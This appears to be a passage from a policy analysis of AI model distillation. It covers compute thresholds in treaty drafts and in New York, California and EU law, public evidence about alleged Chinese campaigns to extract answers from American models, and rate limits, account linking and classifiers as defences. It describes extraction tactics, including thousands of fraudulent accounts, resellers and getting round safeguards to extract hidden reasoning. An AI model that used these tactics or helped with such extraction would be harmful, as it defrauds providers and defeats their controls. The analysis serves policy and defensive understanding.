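If the state had to train the base model itself, the November 2025 draft would ban the run in the example. The other three proposals would allow it without a licence, because 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is only about a third of their lowest compute limit. Under Aguirre's proposal, the run would avoid a licence only if the base model had no AI teacher of its own.

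The speed limits would matter more. Running at 40 per cent of its top speed, a cluster just below Aguirre's licensing limit would take about 100 days to train the base model, and one just below Miotti's limit would take 2.7 years.

A state that had no base model to download and wanted to stay below 10²² FLOP could train a 32-billion-weight model on only 52 billion tokens, compared with 18 trillion in the example. It could train a 1.5-billion-weight model, the size of DeepSeek's smallest student, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Such a small model might do one narrow task well, but would probably be poor at most others.

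The base model could also give an agency a simpler basis for regulating the student. If the base is a declared model, the student contains weights the agency already oversees, and a rule on fine-tuned models would cover it whoever the teacher was. Proving that the student contains a particular base may be easier than proving that it learned from particular answers. This approach would not work if the base model was below the threshold, as it is under three of the four proposals here, or if its developer released it before the treaty and the treaty exempts small modifications.

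### Why lower limits would not solve the problem

The technical body in the November 2025 draft could respond by lowering the limits. Scher and colleagues let its head do so immediately for up to 30 days if there is a security risk. After that, the United States and China must both agree. A monitored limit of 10²¹ FLOP would cover the distillation run in the example.

Smaller training runs would fall below the thresholds. The Shanghai researchers who distilled OpenAI's o1 used 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-weight model. If those examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in roughly two hours.

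Inspectors would also have to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 or more H100s. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive cooling equipment on the outside. By their figures, 16 chips would draw about 16 kilowatts, and even a 100-kilowatt load is too common among commercial customers to stand out.

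Other parts of the November 2025 draft could help a little. It restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", which might include new forms of distillation, but using a well-known method to train a model is hardly research. For training runs above 10²² FLOP, developers may use only techniques on an approved list, so the technical body could refuse to approve distillation. Scher and colleagues also suggest that members could bar non-members from using AI models through APIs, but they did not put this in the treaty text, and such a ban would not affect a member state that cheats.

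The gap exists partly because the draft is meant to prevent superintelligence and allows people to keep using existing models. A student that is somewhat worse than its teacher doesn't bring superintelligence much closer, even if an army uses it. An agency that also wanted to control military uses would need rules that Scher and colleagues had little reason to write.

### New York's distillation clause and its price floor

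Existing laws have different purposes too, but they show how legislators have tried to include distillation in a legal definition. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models only if their compute cost more than $5 million.

That price floor was very high for distillation. The run in the worked example takes about 2,160 chip-hours, which would cost about $6,500 at an assumed rental price of $3 per hour, less than a seven-hundredth of the floor. The answers would cost more than the training, because 8 billion tokens cost $120,000 at an assumed $15 per million.

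Training the base model would cost about $7.3 million at the same rental price. If a court counted this towards the student's compute cost, the student would be above the floor, even though someone else had paid for the base model. If the court counted only the distillation run, the clause would not cover the student.

Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the Act applied to "large developers", who had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warned that, under the clause, a start-up with $30 million in capital would face the Act's full safety duties after spending $5 million on distillation. This appears to be wrong, because a company with $30 million could not have spent enough on training to qualify as a large developer.

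The same spending test made the clause weak against laboratories that distil other companies' models to save money, since they may never spend $100 million on training. In practice, the clause would mostly have covered smaller models that the largest developers distilled from their own large ones.

The governor gave general public reasons for the amendment that removed the clause. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she said in her signing memorandum that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The quoted passage does not mention distillation.

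California's current law, SB 53, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the amended New York Act. It also counts fine-tuning and other modifications in the same way, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so it too seems to leave out the compute of a distilled student's teacher. Both laws define a "large" developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a state laboratory with no customers would not qualify.

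### Europe's count and its other route

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A recital includes synthetic data generation in this total, but counting the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs would add very little to the student's.

A teacher needs about two operations per active weight to write each token. If it uses a trillion weights for every token and the state keeps only one answer in four, producing the 8 billion tokens in the example would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6 per cent of the European threshold. An API customer couldn't make this estimate for most commercial models, because their providers don't publish the number of weights. The recital also probably wasn't meant to include work done on another company's chips.

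Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies another's model generally becomes responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos had earlier proposed a stricter test for the United States, which would count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original compute. They based this on published experiments in which 14.4 per cent more compute reduced a model's prediction error by 2 per cent, about the smallest statistically clear improvement.

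The distillation run in the example uses 0.09 per cent of the base model's compute, far below both limits. Both limits are based on the assumption that a little extra training changes a model only a little. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student shows that this assumption can be badly wrong, because its large gain in mathematics came from a distillation run that was probably no larger than the one in the example. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that some methods produce large gains with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute.

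European law also has a way to cover a student model that doesn't depend on its training compute or on which model it was distilled from. The 10²⁵ figure only creates a presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below it because of its capabilities. This could cover a strong general-purpose student but would be less useful against one that excels at a single military task. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

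The AI Diffusion rule, which the US government published in January 2025 and rescinded that May, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would not have affected a foreign customer who only collected answers through an API.

### Two proposed remedies

One of the two remedies that Pistillo and Villalobos recommend is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. This would put it at 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁵ FLOP in the United States. The US figure is based on an executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

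The European threshold would cover the student in the example if the regulator counted the base model's compute, but the student would fall below the American threshold either way. If the regulator counted only the distillation run, the European threshold would have to fall by a factor of more than 3,000 to cover it.

The factor of ten is a rough guess. The cases that Pistillo and Villalobos collected include a student that matched ordinary training with 60 per cent less compute, a factor of 2.5, and another that took 50 times less compute to train than its teacher. Some of their other figures measure the student's size rather than the compute needed to train it. All the examples predate the reasoning models that DeepSeek and others now distil.

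A lower threshold would also cover more developers. Pistillo and Villalobos considered this manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of 2024. But they note that distillation is cheap and that a team of six built one of their examples. The number of regulated developers could therefore grow quickly.

Their other remedy is to regulate every student whose teacher was above the threshold. This works much better on the example, because the student's own compute no longer matters. But the regulator has to know who the teacher was and how much compute its training took. Developers often keep the amount of compute secret, so an honest customer might not know whether the rule applied. A public list of declared models would solve that part of the problem, since the customer would only have to check whether the teacher was on it.

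A chain of students is harder to deal with. Suppose the state trains one small model on the declared teacher's answers, then uses that model to train another. The second student's teacher is below the threshold, so the wording that Pistillo and Villalobos propose would not cover the second student, and neither would New York's original clause. In the example, the extra step would take another week on 16 chips and probably lose some ability. Aguirre's accounting avoids this weakness, but it could bring thousands of later models under the agency's authority if they were all trained on the answers of a single widely used student.

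### How much descent is enough?

Any rule about ancestry needs some minimum, because nobody would call a model a derivative for learning from one answer. A sensible minimum is hard to find.

A minimum based on the amount of AI-written text in the training data could also catch developers who train on ordinary web text, if it were low enough to catch the deliberate distiller in the example. The distiller's 8 billion tokens of answers are equal to only 0.04 per cent of the base model's 18 trillion. A developer who trains on 18 trillion tokens of web text, of which AI models wrote one in a thousand, uses 18 billion AI-written tokens, more than twice as many as the distiller, and may not know which models wrote them.

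The web text probably comes from many different models, so a separate minimum for each teacher would help if developers could tell which model wrote each passage. But careful distillers who need very few examples would fall below it. The Shanghai researchers' 10,750 examples would come to only about 100 million tokens at the length assumed above.

A regulator could instead measure how much the student gained from its teacher. With the base model and the training data, the regulator's engineers could repeat the fine-tuning without the teacher's answers and compare the results. This would take little computing in the example, where each repetition runs for less than a week on two servers. But it is hard to decide what should replace the answers. Even with reinforcement learning as the substitute, DeepSeek's researchers reached the opposite conclusion from Javaheri and colleagues about whether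 it works better than distillation. The same student could therefore appear to have gained a great deal from its teacher or almost nothing, depending on the comparison. The test also needs the developer's training data, which a state that is hiding a model won't supply.

New York's requirement of "similar or equivalent capabilities" was a simpler version of this idea. It would have protected most people who train on web text, because their models seldom match the best ones, but it might also have protected the student model with narrow military capabilities.

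Purpose may be a better criterion than quantity. A rule could cover anyone who knowingly collects a declared model's answers to train another model. It would include the Shanghai researchers' small dataset and exclude the developer whose web text happens to contain AI writing. It could also extend to a model trained on a student's answers, if the developer knew where that student came from. Someone who downloads a published collection of answers would usually know their source, because such collections tend to name the model that produced them.

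Adding purpose to the definition would narrow it and make the evidence harder to find. An inspector can at least measure amounts of compute and text. To show purpose, an agency would have to establish who asked the questions, what they did with the answers and what they knew about the source.

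## What is known about DeepSeek, OpenAI and the later cases?

American companies say they have traced millions of queries to Chinese laboratories and have described some of their evidence. Chinese researchers have published papers about training models on answers from American models. But people close to the industry disagree about how much those answers contributed to China's best models, and nobody has published proof that the Chinese government directed the work.

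Most of the accusations combine four claims, each of which needs a different kind of proof:

1. A laboratory put the questions. A provider's usage records can show this if they connect the accounts to the laboratory.
2. The laboratory trained a model on the answers. Proof would come from its training data, an admission or an insider. Queries alone are not enough, because laboratories also question rival models to compare scores, and their programmers use them for everyday work.
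3. The answers mattered to the result. The best test is to train the model again without them, which requires the laboratory's data.
4. A state directed the work. This takes evidence of orders, payments or close coordination between officials and the laboratory.

### What Microsoft reportedly saw

In autumn 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, saw people extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft alerted OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) made this public, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter.

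The timing fits, since DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. But the account leaves out how much data the group took, which OpenAI models it queried and what it asked. The researchers thought only that a link to DeepSeek was possible. Microsoft declined to comment.

The story came out two days after R1's success helped cut the value of technology stocks by almost $1 trillion. Investors wanted to know whether DeepSeek had matched American models so cheaply, and American companies had a stake in the answer.

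On 28 January 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not describe the evidence. OpenAI more cautiously told Bloomberg that it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models, and promised to share more as it learned more. O'Brien and Chan (2025) pointed out in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* that neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence of intellectual property theft.

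When users asked DeepSeek's chatbot what model it was, it often answered that it was ChatGPT. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told O'Brien and Chan that this was most likely because DeepSeek had trained it on millions of conversations with ChatGPT. These answers are weak evidence, because chatbots often give false answers and a model can pick up ChatGPT's name from web pages that quote it. Lutz Finger, a technology investor who lectures at Cornell, thought that DeepSeek had probably used distillation but that proof would be hard to find, since the technique is easy to disguise.

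### The House committee's finding

In April 2025, the US Congress's House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful model distillation techniques", according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek employees got round safeguards in OpenAI's models to extract the models' reasoning.

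That was more specific than anything OpenAI had said in January, because it identified employees and described what they took. But the evidence was still OpenAI's own description of records that outsiders could not examine. Nor does it establish that the distillation was "unlawful". Distillation is not illegal in itself, and whether breaking a provider's terms of service makes it illegal is a separate legal question. The committee was also arguing for a policy. According to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*, it wanted the government to strengthen export controls while preparing for the possibility that they would fail.

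### DeepSeek's reply to its referees

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. It made two main statements.

In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers write that they trained V3's base model, from which they built R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They had noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. They also write that they did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the last phase of this training.

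DeepSeek's researchers also told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Scientific American's reprint of *Nature*'s own news story.

If both statements are true, OpenAI's answers reached R1 mainly as published outputs, and the web pages could explain why the chatbot called itself ChatGPT. But the statement about web pages covers only the base model, and the statement to the referees covers only reasoning examples. Neither covers the examples DeepSeek later used to fine-tune V3, some of which it reused for R1, or the possible use of an American model to grade answers.

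DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper, so outsiders cannot check what it contains. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company has said that it obtains proprietary datasets from other companies under signed agreements. A supplier could have used an American model to generate some of that data without anyone at DeepSeek querying the model.

Outside researchers were fairly satisfied. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told *Nature* that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But other laboratories' attempts to replicate DeepSeek's method suggested that it was probably good enough without them. Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University,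 said in the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company had "basically showed its hand", which let others verify and improve its algorithms.

Tunstall's point is relevant to whether OpenAI's answers mattered. Replications can show that DeepSeek could have built R1 without copying from OpenAI, but they can't show that it actually did so.

The supplement also suggests that R1's ability to reason came partly from its base model's training data, rather than from reinforcement learning alone. The base model was trained on a great deal of worked mathematics and code, which helped it produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the good ones. If the training data included answers from OpenAI's models, those answers may have contributed to R1 even though no one at DeepSeek set out to collect them. They were probably not essential,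 because reinforcement learning also worked on the August 2024 Qwen model, which predates reasoning models.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee in a memo that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, and that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used indirect routes to reach OpenAI's models. This was a firmer accusation than in January 2025, when OpenAI was only reviewing indications of distillation, but outsiders still could not verify the link between the accounts and the employees.

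Anthropic published far more detail later that month, reporting that three Chinese laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. The exchanges were divided unevenly among the laboratories, as the table shows. The shares are calculated from the three laboratories' combined total.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share | What it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
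|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 21% | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | Coding by agents, use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

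Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three identifications, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It did not publish the account records, and the one prompt it printed only approximates those it saw. Its disclosure is still the best public evidence that the laboratories sent the queries, because Anthropic named them and explained how it traced each one.

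Anthropic also gives some evidence of training. It says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to take a finished answer and write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it. An everyday user would have little reason to ask for this repeatedly, but developers of reasoning models need such material. Other prompts asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

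The case against MiniMax is stronger on this point. Anthropic was watching the traffic before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. A company collecting training data would want to do this, but so would programmers who prefer the newest model. The size of the campaign and its focus on a few abilities make training the more likely explanation.

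The disclosure contains much less evidence about whether the answers mattered, particularly for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than the 264,000 or more comparisons it had its own V3 model make to build a single grader, but about 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai researchers' whole dataset. Depending on what DeepSeek asked and what it kept, the exchanges could have been a minor experiment or an important part of a model's training. Anthropic did not name the DeepSeek model that benefited or say when DeepSeek made the queries, so its evidence cannot settle the earlier argument about R1.

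### The American government joins in

In April 2026 the White House took up the accusation in a memo, blaming organisations based mainly in China for distilling American models on an industrial scale. The same month, the House Select Committee accused China of extracting abilities from American developers through "industrial-scale fraud" (Pearson, 2026, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*).

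In July the United States accused Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. At about that time, Chinese technology companies refused to meet American congressional advisers who were on a fact-finding trip to China, according to Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*.

The US government's fullest public account is a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known internationally as Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

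The agencies list the American models that each company allegedly used and the abilities it sought. For DeepSeek, they do not explain how they traced the queries, give sample prompts, or say how many accounts were involved. They may have relied heavily on information from the American companies. If so, the advisory adds little independent support to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported.

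The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development work. This inference is weak, because a large number of queries shows only that a company wanted the answers. Billions of tokens would be enough to matter, since DeepSeek trained its own student models on about 4.3 billion, but whether they did matter depends on what the companies would have achieved without them.

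### The dates don't fit the original R1

The entry on DeepSeek has a more basic problem with its dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1 and V3, and a few were not yet available by mid-2025.

| American model on the list | First available |
|---|---|
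| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 or April 2025, depending on which model the agencies mean |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Nano", probably GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
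| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

R1 came out on 20 January 2025. At most three of the listed models could have helped to train it, and none of the three writes out long reasoning before answering. The list omits the obvious candidate, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. The listed abilities also match R1 poorly. They include legal work, creative writing and coaching, but not mathematics or programming contests, for which R1 became famous.

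Part of this has an innocent explanation, which is that DeepSeek kept releasing new versions under the same names, including a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May and V3.2 in December. If the agencies meant the whole series, most of the list is possible. But "mid-2025" would still be wrong for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September. The agencies also describe R1 as "released in early 2025" in the same passage.

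The entry on MiniMax has a similar difficulty. The agencies say the company distilled Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, but it released an updated version in December.

The accusations could still be true despite these errors, because the agencies may have had good records of who queried which model and then summarised them carelessly. But the advisory cannot support the claim that DeepSeek built the original R1 by distilling most of these models, and its other details deserve less trust than a document from three security agencies would normally get.

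The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its paper that the figure covered only training and not earlier research. At the $15 per million tokens assumed earlier for API answers, ten billion tokens of distilled data would add $150,000, or less than 3 per cent. Any large saving would have come from using a teacher model that somebody else had paid to develop.

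### Chinese papers that name American teachers

The clearest proof that Chinese developers have trained models on answers from American models comes from the developers themselves. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers and other documents and concluded, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that distillation had grown from academic experiments into a mainstream industrial practice. Companies have developed software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the material.

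Some papers name the teacher model. In April 2025, researchers at Alibaba described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o plan how several AI agents should work together on programming problems, then using the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

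The researchers say what they did, so we don't have to infer training from the pattern of queries. They also published it, which suggests that they regarded it as normal research. The papers don't show how the companies trained their leading models. A paper about a small Qwen model for other languages is not evidence that Alibaba distilled Claude to improve its models' programming, which is part of what the American agencies allege. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters.

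An agency could easily use this kind of evidence, but developers publish such papers because distillation has so far carried little penalty. If admitting to distillation brought their models under inspection, they would probably stop naming the models they distilled from.

### How much the answers mattered

A US official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

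All three spoke anonymously, and each side has reasons to prefer its own account. An American official who supports chip controls has to explain why Chinese models kept improving despite them, and distillation would explain this without counting against the controls. Anthropic openly argues that people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as evidence that the controls don't work, when the progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. People close to the Chinese companies have reason to want credit for their own engineering.

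The size of the gap between American and Chinese models is also uncertain, which makes it hard to say what narrowed it. In April 2025 the House Select Committee put the American lead at about three months, compared with a commonly quoted 18. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the same committee a year later, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023.

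The technical evidence is closer to the view of the two people who spoke for the Chinese side, at least for DeepSeek. R1's reinforcement learning method worked for other laboratories, and DeepSeek's published engineering was good enough for others to copy. But distillation was also extremely effective when DeepSeek used its own model as the teacher, so large numbers of well-chosen answers from Claude or GPT-5 very likely helped someone. How much distillation contributed probably differs between companies. MiniMax sent nearly 90 times as many queries to Claude as DeepSeek did, so we can infer little about one company from the other.

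### What Chinese officials have said

The accusation of state involvement is much milder than the language around it. The American agencies say only that the six companies acted "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government", which doesn't mean the government ordered them to. The advisory presents no evidence even of this knowledge in its discussion of who was responsible.

Chinese officials knew of the complaints by July 2026 at the latest. That month, US Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some collection of answers from American models could amount to intellectual property theft. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, it said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft, but it made no concrete commitments.

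The Chinese government also encourages distillation in general, because it wants AI that is cheaper and easier to use across Chinese manufacturing, and small distilled models suit factories well. But the government documents that Reuters reviewed do not instruct companies to distil American models. DeepSeek's interest in politically safe answers doesn't show that the government directed the company either, because any company offering a chatbot in China needs such answers to comply with censorship rules.

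China's commerce ministry officially replied on 9 September 2026, calling the American accusations groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones, and that the United States was treating a normal commercial matter as aggression to protect its dominance. The ministry also said that some American companies had themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and it promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

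The ministry is right that the technique is common. But the American complaint is also about fraudulent accounts and breaches of access restrictions. In the reply that Xinhua reports, the ministry doesn't address these or deny that the six companies queried American models. Its comparison with American companies is incomplete because many Chinese models have public weights, and developers can distil these without creating false accounts. The ministry didn't name the American companies it had in mind, so its claim is as hard to check as some of Washington's.

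The public evidence suggests that the Chinese government tolerates distillation of American models and benefits from it, but does not show that the government planned it. An inspection agency could face the same situation, in which a government defends a practice in general but denies involvement in any particular case.

### Military interest in the accused companies' models

The most detailed public evidence on military use comes from a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee published on 20 November 2026. The committees mainly investigated American companies that use Chinese models with public weights, but they also examined Chinese military purchasing records.

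IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes what the records contain:

- In October 2024, a notice called for Zhipu's GLM models to run on a military office network.
- A January 2026 request was for servers for a command system, on which developers could work with both Qwen and DeepSeek.
- In May 2026, it asked for comments on a project to write software and build AI agents on an internal network with no internet connection. The project named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax.
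- On 10 July 2026, a notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise attacking and defending computer systems. The model had to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

Another July notice asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist doctors, so military use does not always mean weapons.

These notices name models from five of the six companies that the American agencies accuse, all but StepFun. They are good evidence that the Chinese military wants the models. But they describe what it hoped to buy, and the committees did not identify any live operation in which it had used DeepSeek. The notices also do not show that the military wanted anything the models had learned from American models. Its interest in GLM dates from October 2024, well before the distillation of GPT-5.5 that the agencies attribute to Zhipu.

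A separate annex to the report covers Zhipu. People associated with the 1st Bureau of the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence writing, that phrase usually means that the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated well enough for a firmer judgement. The report gives no account of what the visitors discussed.

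Zhipu is nonetheless the closest real case to the five-step escape. The House Homeland Security Committee's report cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattacks on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST, the American standards agency, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable yet released with public weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude by mid-2026. A military cyber unit visited the company in August.

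These facts may all be true even if the story they suggest is not. The visitors may have discussed something else, and Zhipu may have developed much of the model's skill itself. The House report also does not independently confirm the distillation. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report draws on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, and it lists the September advisory among its sources. A classified annex may contain stronger evidence.

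In its April 2025 report on DeepSeek, the House Select Committee claimed another military link, saying that the company sends Americans' data through infrastructure connected to a firm that Washington has designated a Chinese military company. That claim concerns where users' data goes and is not evidence that the military uses DeepSeek's models or had any part in training them.

Public weights make the military's role especially hard to establish. Any army can download these models and run them on an isolated network without telling the developer, so it can benefit from the distillation without taking part in it. An agency that found one of these models on a military system would have evidence of military use, but it would still have to prove that the model was trained on a declared teacher's answers and that the state had arranged this rather than downloaded a publicly available model.

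## Can rate limits and usage monitoring stop distillation or record it?

Rate limits and usage monitoring can make distillation slower and more expensive, but there is no good evidence that they can stop a determined state. They are better at recording distillation, provided the suspect doesn't control the records.

Stopping distillation can also conflict with recording it. If a provider bans an account at once, the account can't collect more answers, but the provider learns less about who is behind it than if it had kept watching. A banned laboratory may also move to a provider that keeps worse records.

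### How much a rate limit slows a distiller

A rate limit caps how much each account can use a model in a given time. Suppose a provider allows one million tokens of answers per account per day. The distiller in the earlier worked example needs 8 billion tokens, which would take one account 8,000 days, or about 22 years. With 20,000 accounts, it would take less than ten hours. Anthropic counted more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts in the three campaigns it disclosed in February 2026.

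A lower limit would mostly hurt other customers. To make 20,000 accounts take a year to collect the data, the provider would have to limit each one to about 1,100 tokens a day, or one answer every nine days at the length assumed in the example.

It is even harder to stop someone from collecting a small dataset. The Shanghai researchers' examples would come to about 100 million tokens. At a million tokens a day per account, one account could collect that many in three and a half months, and ten accounts could do it in 11 days.

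In real distillation campaigns, many accounts sent surprisingly little traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains enough figures to estimate the average pace of four campaigns.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | busiest day, between May and July | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu | ten days in June | 273 | about 280 |
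| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot | ten days | 5,380 | about 6 |

These are averages, and some accounts probably carried other traffic too. Even so, a limit low enough to stop Moonshot would have stopped most ordinary customers. Alibaba's accounts were busier, but a programmer using a coding tool on a long task could also send hundreds of requests in a day. At its busiest, Alibaba could have collected the worked example's 800,000 answers in under seven hours.

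A limit therefore works only if the provider can prevent one customer from opening many accounts. If every account had to belong to a different verified company, a state with 100 cooperative companies would need 80 days to collect 8 billion tokens. The state could probably do this, but it would have to find 100 companies that could pass the checks and keep the secret.

### Identity checks and linked accounts

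Anthropic can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as resale of Claude or use from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and it bans accounts that fail the check. It doesn't rely on checking every customer's identity in advance, so a distiller who raises no suspicion may never be checked. Intermediaries also use login details stolen from legitimate customers, so the identity on file is the victim's.

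Anthropic also looks for signs that many accounts are linked, and tries to trace the whole group to one organisation before acting. Banning accounts piecemeal achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several laboratories used the same resellers. Linking accounts can therefore lead an investigator to a reseller without showing which customer received a particular answer.

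The think tank IAPS argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that industry defences are necessary but insufficient, partly because detection needs credible enforcement behind it. A provider can close accounts and sue, but it can't inspect a foreign laboratory or punish a government.

### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier is a program that sorts requests, here into likely distillation and ordinary use, but the two can look identical. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI companies, notes in an issue brief that each of the common methods for extracting a model's reasoning also has harmless uses. For example, a teacher may want a worked solution, and a software company may want a model to grade answers.

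Some of the questions came from real users. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers to those customers, and saved exchanges for training. Xiaomi saved its users' conversations and later replayed them through Claude. To a classifier that processed only the question, many of these would be indistinguishable from ordinary requests for help with code.

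Anthropic says its newest classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. That is low, but a provider handles a huge number of legitimate requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is distillation and the classifier catches 95 per cent of those. In a million requests, it would correctly flag 950 and could wrongly flag up to 999, so up to about half of its flags could be false.

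False alarms are tolerable when a flag only blocks a request, because the customer can usually rephrase and try again. A single flag would be poor evidence for an accusation against a state. Many flags on linked accounts are much stronger evidence, although the errors may not be independent. For example, a company that grades exam answers all day could set off the same false alarm repeatedly.

### Keeping the reasoning out of reach

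Providers can also limit how much another model can learn from each answer without restricting the customer's access. They do this mainly by hiding the reasoning trace, so some customers try to get the model to reveal it and providers try to stop them.

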